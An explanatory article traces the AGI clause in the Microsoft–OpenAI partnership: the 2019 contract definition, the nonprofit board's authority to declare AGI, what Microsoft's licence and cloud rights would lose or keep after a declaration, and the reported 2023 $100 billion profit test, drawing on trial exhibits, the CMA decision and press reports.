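# The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and who declares AGI

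## What was the AGI clause, and why did the two companies agree to it?

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under these terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and later some payments between the two companies, depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and until October 2025 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the authority to decide whether such a system existed.

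| Version | What it provided | Where the term comes from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence covers only technology short of AGI | The contract; company statements |
| January 2023 | A profit test for AGI, of about $100 billion, reportedly joins the definition | Press reports of investor documents |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI | Company announcement |
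| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technical progress | Company announcement |

The 36-page 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which is a copy of an item from The Verge. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the other versions through OpenAI's successive public statements. The evidence for the 2023 version is weaker. Neither company announced it, and the profit test became known when The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents OpenAI had given its investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the older definition.

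### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and wealthy backers committed at least $1 billion. Kahn (2019) reported in the Fortune article *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that the founders wanted a counterweight to the large technology companies, and that Musk in particular worried about one company owning the intellectual property for AGI.

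In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles and the source of the definition of AGI that later went into the contract. OpenAI wrote that its mission was to ensure that AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values and came close to AGI first. The Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

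The Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, not by how it thinks. That definition suits a mission statement but is loose as a contract term, because it leaves open which jobs count, how to weigh them and what "outperform" requires. Willison complains that a commercial agreement needs something more concrete. OpenAI's public descriptions of AGI also varied. When it announced the Microsoft deal, it described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could do most paid work better than people do and still fall well short of that description.

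OpenAI needed more money because it believed that AGI would require ever larger amounts of computing power. Its main rivals were part of companies with their own cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for servers. Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, had left the board in February 2018. To address this, OpenAI announced a new for-profit company called OpenAI LP in March 2019, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years (OpenAI, 2019).

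OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor agreed in writing that the Charter came before their returns, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

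OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits". In 2019 the company declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of those shares.

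### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to figures jurors heard at the Musk trial (Quartz, 2026). The 2021 investment did not become public until 2023. Microsoft invested again in October 2024, but the companies have kept the amount confidential.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the most reliable outside description of what Microsoft received in return. In this decision, Britain's competition regulator examined the agreements to see whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. Microsoft's central right was a licence to use OpenAI's intellectual property, such as its models, in Microsoft's own products. Under this exclusive licence, OpenAI kept the same rights for itself but could not grant them to a third company. The regulator also found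 that the licence excluded intellectual property relating to AGI, to which OpenAI alone kept the rights.

Besides the licence, the partnership included a revenue share and cloud exclusivity. Under a revenue share, one company pays the other a percentage of what it earns from the technology, and the CMA found that these payments ran in both directions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's reported share at roughly 20 percent. Under cloud exclusivity, OpenAI had to rent its computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so that some of the money Microsoft invested could come back to it as sales. That exclusivity began to loosen in January 2025.

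OpenAI said publicly that once its board decided the company had attained AGI, such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The exclusion from IP licenses is clear, but "other commercial terms" is vague and covers a good deal of money.

### Why OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence

OpenAI (2019) announced the Microsoft investment on 22 July, in a post by Greg Brockman, then its chairman. Brockman wrote that building AI cost a great deal and that the obvious way to pay for it was to make a product, but that this would change OpenAI's focus. OpenAI would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. The CMA found that the 2019 agreements went further and made Microsoft solely responsible for commercializing new technologies from the partnership, and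 that OpenAI gained permission to sell some itself only in 2021. AGI was the main thing OpenAI held back from Microsoft.

The post explains why OpenAI would license some of its technology, but not why the licence should stop at AGI. Brockman came closer to explaining this in emailed answers to Kahn, who had asked how the deal fit with a laboratory founded to resist corporate control. He replied that OpenAI was licensing technology to fund its effort to build AGI "so we can fulfill our mission", and that it would refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if doing so went against that mission. OpenAI also told Kahn that AGI, if it ever arrived, was certain to be worth many times the cap on investors' returns, so most of the value would go to humanity at large.

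That last argument has a gap, which the AGI clause fills. A profit cap limits what Microsoft can take out as an investor, but not what it earns by putting OpenAI's models into its own software or selling access to them through its cloud. If the licence had included AGI, Microsoft could have respected the cap and still collected a large part of AGI's value through its own sales. Excluding AGI from the licence prevented this. This is an inference from how the terms fit together, since OpenAI appealed to its mission only in general terms in its 2019 statements. But Microsoft's finance chief had noticed the same feature of the deal from Microsoft's side, as her email below shows.

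Journalists usually give a broader motive. The Decoder writes that the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. This motive does not appear in the July announcement, but the interpretation is still strong because it matches both the Charter's promise about concentrated power and Musk's worry when OpenAI was founded.

OpenAI's negotiators kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence but gave Microsoft power over another safeguard, the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a founder of its rival Anthropic, had made that promise his top safety demand during the Microsoft talks. According to his notes, which the New Yorker obtained and Tech Brew summarized, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger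 with such a project. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, released in the Musk case, is consistent with this. It lists mergers among the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, and Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the investors' money.

### Why Microsoft accepted

Eighteen months before the deal, Microsoft was close to losing interest in OpenAI, according to internal emails reported by GeekWire, a Seattle news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit. Microsoft had agreed in 2016 to supply OpenAI with $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked for far more, 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the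 chips that run AI models.

Google's work on language changed Scott's mind. On 12 June 2019 he sent an email with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been dismissive while AI laboratories competed at games, but then he saw them apply the same infrastructure to language. Google had built a language model called BERT. Microsoft had the design, but needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computing systems were inadequate. In that time, Google had put BERT into production and moved on to bigger models. Scott could already see the effect in Google's search results and in Gmail's automatic completion of sentences. He judged Microsoft to be multiple years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and wrote that he had become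 "very, very worried".

Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He said it was a very good email that explained why he wanted to do the deal. The exchange is the best evidence there is of Microsoft's motive for investing, partly because nobody wrote it with the Musk case in mind. It first became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) is one of several news reports on it. The court's public copy is heavily redacted. The unredacted text covers infrastructure, talent and Google, and does not mention AGI.

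Gates opposed the investment. Nadella testified in a deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own" AI in-house. In a later interview, reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates warning, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". By Nadella's account, he and Scott decided to go ahead because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. Gates doubted that OpenAI would produce much of value, and neither of his recorded objections concerned a clause that might one day cut off Microsoft's access to its technology.

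On 14 July 2019, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the cap on Microsoft's return was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and so, in her view, neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its investment. Bass (2019) gave a similar commercial explanation on the day of the announcement in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, writing that Microsoft wanted cloud customers and a way to show off Azure's AI capabilities. On this view, the deal could be very profitable in the years before AGI, however the clause worked out afterwards.

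There is less evidence about why Microsoft accepted the clause than about why it invested, and most of it is journalism written in hindsight. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The Decoder says "everyone laughed at" the clause at the time. These accounts appeared after the clause had become a source of conflict, when a story about executives who failed to foresee the problem had an obvious appeal.

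Still, some older facts support them. In the email thread of January 2018, Harry Shum, who then led Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, which would make the decision about AGI, but Microsoft never used that right. If it had expected the decision soon, it would have had good reason to appoint someone, although it may have had other reasons not to, such as how a seat would look to competition regulators.

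In much grander public language, Microsoft (2019) presented the partnership as a way to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence", although AGI was the one product its licence excluded. Some executives may have believed in that promise. They could still sign the deal if they expected years of cloud revenue and better products before AGI arrived.

Microsoft had more to lose from the clause as it came to rely on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had sold the personal computer but left the software, and most of the profit, to Microsoft, then its young supplier. Nadella told the court in May 2026, in testimony that GeekWire covered, that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and a second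 for its own researchers. He said he wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property because Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

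## What did the 2019 contract say, and who could declare AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed the contract in July 2019, together with Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned online summary of filings in Musk's lawsuit, calls it the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. The companies signed another agreement of the same kind with each later investment, so there were several by the time journalists began to write about "the contract". A term they reported in 2024 or 2025 may date from 2021 or 2023 and have no counterpart in the 2019 text.

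That text came out in early May 2026, during the trial. Lopatto and Field (2026) quoted one sentence from it, the definition of AGI, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live log for The Verge. The definition therefore comes from the contract itself. The evidence for the rest of the clause consists of OpenAI's public statements, the CMA's decision and press reports, which do not always agree.

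### The definition

Journalists had long assumed that the contract used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, and it did, almost word for word. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition was unchanged. The 2019 definition became public only about two months later, in the trial exhibit.

The contract's definition of AGI differs slightly from the Charter's, describing "a highly autonomous system" rather than "highly autonomous systems". The singular could matter in a contract. Suppose OpenAI had dozens of specialised models, including one that wrote software better than programmers and another that read scans better than radiologists. Together they might outperform people at most paid work, though no single model would. Microsoft could argue that AGI had not arrived and that its licence still covered every model.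 OpenAI could reply that a product which passes each task to the right model is itself a single system.

The definition contains no condition about release, sales or safety, so the board could in principle have declared that an unreleased model was AGI. The word "autonomous" arguably excludes a model that outperforms professionals only when one of them guides it.

Press accounts blurred the definition in two ways. Some reported that the companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit, but that threshold was reportedly added in 2023 and was not in the 2019 contract. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* lists a declaration of AGI and a "set profitability threshold" as things that could end Microsoft's access, without noting that they date from different years. The Information described the trigger as AI that could "outsmart humans", which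 is too loose because the contract compares people and machines at paid work. A system could be superb at mathematics and still fall far short of the definition, because few people are paid to prove theorems.

### The board's decision

Press accounts and OpenAI's public statements agree that OpenAI's board made the decision. TechRepublic reports that the board had "sole authority" to declare AGI, and The Information also names the board as the body that could cut Microsoft off. The companies indirectly confirmed this in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) wrote in announcing that year's agreement that an independent panel would "now" verify any declaration it made. This implies that nobody outside OpenAI had that job before.

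The idea of giving OpenAI's board special power over dangerous technology predates the contract. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits, includes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a "Safety Board" as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he suggested that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In 2017, when the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, an associate of Musk's reported that two of the founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

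Under the 2019 contract, it was up to the board to decide whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. That is closer to a finding of fact than to the judgments about risk that directors routinely make, such as whether to release a system. Finding that a system met this standard would also cause Microsoft a large commercial loss. The founders had designed the board to make decisions about risk, and nothing about it made it especially good at comparing a system's work with that of humans.

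In August 2018 Altman sent Musk a term sheet, which summarized the proposed terms for investors in the company that became OpenAI LP. Under those terms, the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal duties to put another's interests ahead of their own, would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". If the final documents kept these terms, the directors owed Microsoft no loyalty. They could vote to declare AGI because it was good for the mission, without weighing what it would cost Microsoft, the company's largest investor. But OpenAI still had to keep its promises to Microsoft, so a declaration could serve the mission and still break the contract if the system plainly did not meet the definition.

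OpenAI's statements and the press accounts do not give the standard the board's decision had to meet, which determines how much room the board had. "Sole authority" establishes who decides, but not how well founded the decision has to be. Commercial contracts handle this in several ways. If one side may decide "in its sole discretion", the other side can challenge little beyond outright bad faith. If the decision has to be reasonable, the other side can bring evidence against it, which here might be test results showing that the system fails at ordinary office work. A contract can also set an objective definition and let one side apply it first, and the other side can then argue that the answer is wrong. The same sources do not mention a notice period, a procedure for Microsoft to object, or the governing law.

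The companies chose to define AGI, which at least suggests that the board's power to declare it had limits. They could have written that AGI was whatever the board declared it to be. The definition gave Microsoft a standard for judging a declaration.

The board's membership also mattered. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, was a director of OpenAI from March 2019 to February 2023 and a director of Microsoft throughout that time, according to *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*. Musk's complaint alleges that this overlap helped the two companies coordinate. A vote to take technology away from OpenAI's biggest investor would have been a clear conflict of interest for a director of both companies. OpenAI's rule excluding directors with a financial stake from such votes might have dealt with the problem, but it is less clear whether the rule covered a director whose conflict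 came from a seat on the investor's board.

The board never made a determination of AGI, so the closest test of its independence is its decision to fire Altman in November 2023. Brockman testified, in Lopatto and Field's account, that he learned of his own removal from the board in an eight-minute call, with no reason given. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by then, yet its chief executive, Nadella, was also looking for an explanation and phoned Brockman afterward to ask whether something terrible had happened. A board willing to fire Altman without consulting Microsoft could presumably have declared AGI without consulting it too.

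After the board fired Altman, Brockman quit, other employees followed, and they began planning a new company, possibly inside Microsoft. Within days Altman and Brockman were back at OpenAI, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman left the board. Directors who declared AGI against the wishes of OpenAI's managers and Microsoft would have faced the same kind of pressure, so they had much less power in practice than on paper.

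In February 2022, Altman also sent Microsoft plans for a restructuring meant in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a concept in American tax law, which forbids charities to serve private interests. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* takes the passage from the judge's January 2026 order sending the case to trial. If OpenAI had carried out the plan, the power to declare AGI would have had to move to someone else or stay with a nonprofit that no longer controlled the company building the models.

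### What Microsoft would have lost and kept

A declaration would have affected the licence first. The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, which could refer to capability or time. If it refers to capability, the licence covers any system that falls short of AGI, whenever OpenAI builds it. If it refers to time, the licence covers only what OpenAI developed before AGI arrived.

OpenAI's statement that "such a system" is excluded suggests that the exclusion depends on capability, since it covers the AGI but not other models. The CMA's finding that the licence excluded intellectual property relating to AGI also suggests this, though it is broader, because property "relating to" AGI could include the training methods behind a system as well as the system itself. Other evidence suggests that the exclusion depends on timing. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft risked losing "any future versions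 developed beyond that point", and in a passage of the October 2025 announcement that Willison reproduces, Microsoft "continues to have" exclusive rights "until" AGI.

The capability reading of the 2019 contract has somewhat better support. It rests on statements by one of the parties and by a regulator that examined the agreements, while the 2025 announcement describes a later deal. But OpenAI would have had good reason to argue for the other reading, which would have freed all of its future work from the licence at once.

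On either reading, Microsoft would have kept the older models. TechRepublic reports that it could continue using them, and The Information reports that its access to OpenAI's technology ran through 2030. The Information also reports that OpenAI could "cut off access" by declaring AGI, but the other evidence does not suggest that Microsoft's products would have stopped working. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would have kept running on the models it already had.

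Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, so it did not depend on OpenAI's servers to run it. In October 2020, after Musk complained in public that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, Altman explained the deal to him in a text that The Verge reproduces: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products." OpenAI could not switch off a copy that Microsoft held. A declaration of AGI would have limited what Microsoft received in the future, but OpenAI would have had to rely on Microsoft to respect that limit for any newer system already on Microsoft's machines.

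In the same message, Altman wrote that OpenAI kept the freedom to release its work itself, and gave its sale of access to GPT-3 as an example. This is hard to reconcile with the CMA's finding that OpenAI had no permission to sell new technologies itself until 2021. The CMA is the more reliable source on the contract's terms, because it was describing legal documents while Altman was trying to calm an angry co-founder. But OpenAI was offering access to GPT-3 in 2020. Microsoft must have either allowed this or chosen not to object, so the two companies did not always follow the contract strictly.

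Microsoft would have kept the older models after an AGI declaration, but perhaps not exclusively. The word "continues" suggests that its exclusive rights lasted only "until" AGI under the earlier agreements too. If so, OpenAI could then have licensed the same models to competitors such as Amazon or Google.

The effect on revenue is less clear. If the "other commercial terms" in OpenAI's statement included the revenue share, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft nothing on sales of an AGI system. At 20 percent, the rate given in press reports about later years, Microsoft would have given up $200 million for every $1 billion the system earned. That rate may not match the 2019 contract, which the companies wrote before OpenAI had much revenue to share. Payments on older models might have continued in both directions, since those models were still covered by the commercial terms.

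Microsoft had two cloud rights, and a declaration of AGI would probably have affected them differently. The first was to be the only cloud through which customers could reach OpenAI's models. The 2025 announcement explicitly ties this right to AGI, again using the word "continues". The second was to supply the computing power that OpenAI itself used. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* lists exclusive cloud computing and the right to build OpenAI's supercomputers among what Microsoft received under the agreements. If AGI fell outside all commercial terms, OpenAI could perhaps have moved it to another company's servers. But a large AI system needs an enormous amount of specialised hardware, which belonged to Microsoft in the early years of the deal, so OpenAI would have declared AGI while the system was running in Microsoft's buildings.

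Musk seems to have had this sort of dependence in mind in May 2023, when his lawyer was preparing to visit OpenAI and review its agreements. Musk texted that he wanted to know what rights Microsoft had, because he feared the company would have "de facto control over AGI". The contract denied Microsoft legal control but did much less to limit the practical control that came from money and computing power.

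Microsoft could have lost the right to sell AGI and still have had a claim on what OpenAI made from selling it. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the capped-profit company cancelled an investor's claim once AGI arrived, and OpenAI's argument for the caps assumed that investors would collect their share from AGI's profits. The same summary of the filings puts the most that Microsoft could earn on its first $1 billion at $20 billion. But OpenAI had warned investors in its 2018 term sheet that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

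### A model released on each side of a declaration

Suppose that, under these terms, OpenAI releases Model A on a Monday. On Tuesday the board declares that Model B, which is finished but unreleased, is AGI. On Wednesday OpenAI releases Model B.

Microsoft keeps its licence to Model A because the model falls short of AGI and OpenAI developed it before the declaration. Microsoft can build Model A into its office software, sell access to it through Azure and go on sharing the revenue. The licence does not cover Model B, so Microsoft cannot put it in Copilot, and a Microsoft customer who wants it has to buy it from OpenAI. If the exclusion from "other commercial terms" means what it appears to mean, OpenAI keeps all the revenue from Model B.

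If the contract excludes models by capability, Model B falls outside Microsoft's licence because of what it can do, regardless of when OpenAI releases it. OpenAI must have trained Model B on Microsoft's servers over the preceding months. Even if OpenAI had released it on Monday alongside Model A, Microsoft would have had no right to it.

The two readings of "pre-AGI" give the same result for these two models. They come apart in less tidy cases:

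| System | If the licence depends on capability | If the licence depends on time |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, short of AGI | Microsoft keeps it | Microsoft keeps it |
| Model B, which the board has declared to be AGI | Microsoft gets no rights | Microsoft gets no rights |
| A small, cheap model that OpenAI develops a month later | Microsoft gets it | Microsoft gets no rights |
| Model A, if the board decides on Tuesday that Model A is AGI | Microsoft loses it | Microsoft probably keeps it |

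Small models matter here because much of the AI business consists of selling cheap, fast models for routine tasks, which nobody would call AGI. If the licence excluded only models that counted as AGI, Microsoft could have kept receiving these smaller models for years after a declaration and lost only the most advanced systems. It would have received no new models at all if the licence excluded everything developed after the declaration.

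In the last case, the board concludes that Model A, which is already in Microsoft's products, has been AGI all along. If a model's capability determines whether the licence covers it, the licence never covered Model A, and Microsoft has been selling it without the right to do so since Monday. This would matter little after one day, but after a year Microsoft would have built products and signed up customers under a right that the board could remove retroactively. TechRepublic's report that Microsoft could keep existing models suggests that the companies had ruled this out, at least by 2025.

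Even in the simple case, Model A would soon have lost most of its value. Microsoft would have had a good but aging model while its former supplier sold a better one, leaving Microsoft behind a competitor as it was in 2019, when Scott worried about Google's lead.

### The bar on building AGI itself

The contract also limited Microsoft's ability to respond to a declaration by building its own AGI. TechRepublic reports that it barred Microsoft "from developing AGI on its own using OpenAI’s research". The article does not give a date for this term, so it may date from 2019 or from a later agreement.

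Without such a restriction, Microsoft could easily have got around the licence's exclusion of AGI. It had OpenAI's models and could use OpenAI's intellectual property. If the last licensed model was one step short of AGI, Microsoft could have taken that step with its own engineers and supercomputers, and it would then have owned an AGI built largely on OpenAI's work.

Press accounts in 2025 differed on the scope of the ban. Some described it as barring Microsoft from pursuing AGI at all, and others as barring it only from using OpenAI's technology to do so. Under the narrower version, Microsoft could still have pursued AGI with its own researchers and ideas, or with technology bought from another laboratory.

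TechRepublic's wording supports the narrower version. The October 2025 announcement supports the broader one, because it said Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies. If the old bar had covered only work that used OpenAI's property, Microsoft would already have been free to do independent work, and there would have been nothing to announce. OpenAI also kept a separate limit on AGI work in which Microsoft did use OpenAI's property, requiring Microsoft's models to stay within thresholds on computing power until AGI was declared. The companies therefore distinguished between the two kinds of work in 2025 and announced new freedom for independent work. This makes it more likely that the earlier bar had covered both, although a company may also write "now" to make an existing right sound like a concession.

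The two versions may have differed little in practice. Microsoft's engineers had worked with OpenAI's models and methods for years. If one of their own models had begun to approach AGI, Microsoft would have had trouble proving that nothing in it came from OpenAI. The ban also raised the question of what counts as pursuing AGI, since almost any improvement to a general-purpose model is a step in that direction. A threshold on computing power is cruder than a ban on pursuing AGI, but both companies can measure it.

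The bar meant that a declaration could hurt Microsoft more than losing the licence alone would. If the broader version was correct and the bar outlasted a declaration, Microsoft would have had no right to use OpenAI's AGI, build its own or get one from another source. OpenAI's board would have chosen when this began.

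## What did the 2023 agreement add, and why did a profit figure stand for AGI?

In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies signed a new agreement. The agreement reportedly added a second test for AGI, called "sufficient AGI", based on how much profit a system could generate. Microsoft also gained wider access to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

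The contract Lopatto and Field quoted during the trial was from 2019. Outsiders have learned about the 2023 terms only from anonymous sources, investor documents that The Information described, and testimony in May 2026. The reported testimony covers how much OpenAI owed its investors, but only press reports connect those sums to AGI.

### How "sufficient AGI" worked

The profit test for AGI came from OpenAI's capped-profit structure, which limited each investor's total return to a target redemption amount. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The investor documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

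OpenAI therefore had to show what a system could earn, but it did not have to earn the money first. Microsoft then had to agree that the system met the test. According to press reports based on anonymous sources, it could not unreasonably refuse. Such conditions are common in commercial contracts. For example, a landlord who must approve a sublet may refuse a subtenant who cannot pay, but usually may not refuse just to get a higher rent. Microsoft could presumably have challenged OpenAI's forecasts, but wanting to keep its licence would have been a weak reason to refuse.

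Suppose OpenAI had finished a system and forecast that it would earn $12 billion in profit a year for ten years. The total of $120 billion would be enough to pass. Microsoft might have replied that competitors would soon match the system and force prices down, cutting profit to $6 billion a year, or $60 billion over the decade. The system would then fail, even though the two companies agreed about what it could do. Over twenty years, Microsoft's forecast would also add up to $120 billion. The press accounts do not give a period for the calculation, though the result could depend on it.

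It is also unclear how the profit test fit with the board determination, which OpenAI's board could make alone under the 2019 definition. The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to that definition. If so, a system had to pass both tests, and a declaration by the board would have had no effect until Microsoft agreed about the profits. Alternatively, the agreement may have contained two separate triggers with different consequences. TechRepublic's article supports this reading, since it lists a declaration of AGI and a profitability threshold as separate ways Microsoft's access could end. In that case, the board kept its power to declare AGI, and Microsoft had a say only in whether the AGI was "sufficient".

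### Was AGI simply $100 billion in profit?

Popular accounts say that Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. For example, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* describes AGI as OpenAI "generating at least $100 billion in profits". It assumes this means annual profits, but notes that its author could not read The Information's original report. It concludes that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit and expected only about $4 billion of revenue in 2024.

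The passage from The Information, however, describes a total of $100 billion, with no suggestion that OpenAI had to make it in one year. The threshold was based on the profits OpenAI's systems were able to generate, so the company could in principle have met it while unprofitable. The words "only when" make those profits a necessary condition, but they may not have been enough. If the profit test was added to the 2019 definition, OpenAI still had to meet that definition and could not have reached AGI just by selling enough chatbot subscriptions.

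As The Information reported the test, OpenAI had to show only that its technology could earn the $100 billion, so it could have made its case as soon as it had a system and a persuasive forecast. Requiring actual profits could have delayed that by many years. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, and would probably have needed until well into the 2030s to accumulate $100 billion, however capable its systems became.

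Thurrott's complaint that the companies had tied AGI to money instead of intelligence is still partly right. A system's profits depend on competition, prices and the cost of running it, as well as on what it can do. If three companies each released an AGI in the same month, each might make very little money from it.

### Why investors would want a profit test

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have excluded a new system from Microsoft's licence before OpenAI had earned anything from it. Microsoft would then have had no licence to the system, but would have relied on OpenAI to earn the money it owed Microsoft.

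The licence was worth a lot because Microsoft earned money from the partnership in several ways. In his testimony, Nadella listed payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on the investment (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman Day 9*, 2026). This income had not covered Microsoft's costs by September 2025. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's vice president of corporate development, said in a deposition that the company had by then recognized $9.5 billion of revenue from the partnership, against an investment of $13 billion and the cost of the computing power (Field and Lopatto, The Verge's live log, 2026).

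The profit test reduced this risk. Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had a system that could generate enough profit to pay the earliest investors the most they could receive. The licence worked a little like collateral on a loan, except that Microsoft would lose it once OpenAI showed it could pay, even if it had not yet done so.

In a 2023 joke that Willison quotes, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined a simpler arrangement, in which OpenAI built a superintelligence and the investors lost access to it once the board "cut them a check for their capped return and said 'bye'". Under the reported test, the investors could have lost access years before they were paid.

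OpenAI had a good reason to resist a test based on actual profits. Its nonprofit might have wanted to give an AGI away to hospitals, or to release it slowly for safety reasons, and either choice would have reduced profits. If only actual profits counted, OpenAI would have had to exploit the system commercially before it could withhold it from Microsoft. A test based on the system's ability to earn profits avoided this problem, at least on paper.

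The test also matched OpenAI's public claims about AGI. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors. Anyone who believed this would have expected a real AGI to pass a $100 billion test easily. The test also protected Microsoft from a board that declared AGI early, or over a system of modest value, to escape the licence.

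### The four figures

The Information reported the figure of about $100 billion in December 2024. The trial in May 2026 produced three more figures, which are easy to confuse with it.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 billion | The most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive in total; the reported threshold for AGI | Investor documents, in The Information's account |
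| $92 billion | Microsoft's own target redemption amount | A Microsoft memo of January 2023, discussed in court |
| $275 billion | What OpenAI had to make to pay all its investors their targets | Testimony by an expert witness for Musk |
| $6.08 billion | The nonprofit's own target redemption amount | The same expert's testimony |

The $92 billion figure is the best supported of these. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave it in a memo to the company's board, and Nadella confirmed the figures on the witness stand, according to GeekWire. GeekWire calls it a projected return, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats it as Microsoft's goal. Luciano-Adams uses the contract's term, target redemption amount, which makes it a ceiling on what Microsoft could collect. Microsoft may well have hoped to collect that much, but OpenAI had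 not promised that it would. Nadella told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" after Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad".

The $92 billion figure fits the caps that earlier documents describe. It is about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft invested. According to the summary of the court filings, the limit on returns from Microsoft's first $1 billion was $20 billion. That leaves $72 billion for the other $12 billion, or exactly six times the investment. This is consistent with Altman's remark in 2021 that the multiple was by then in "single digits".

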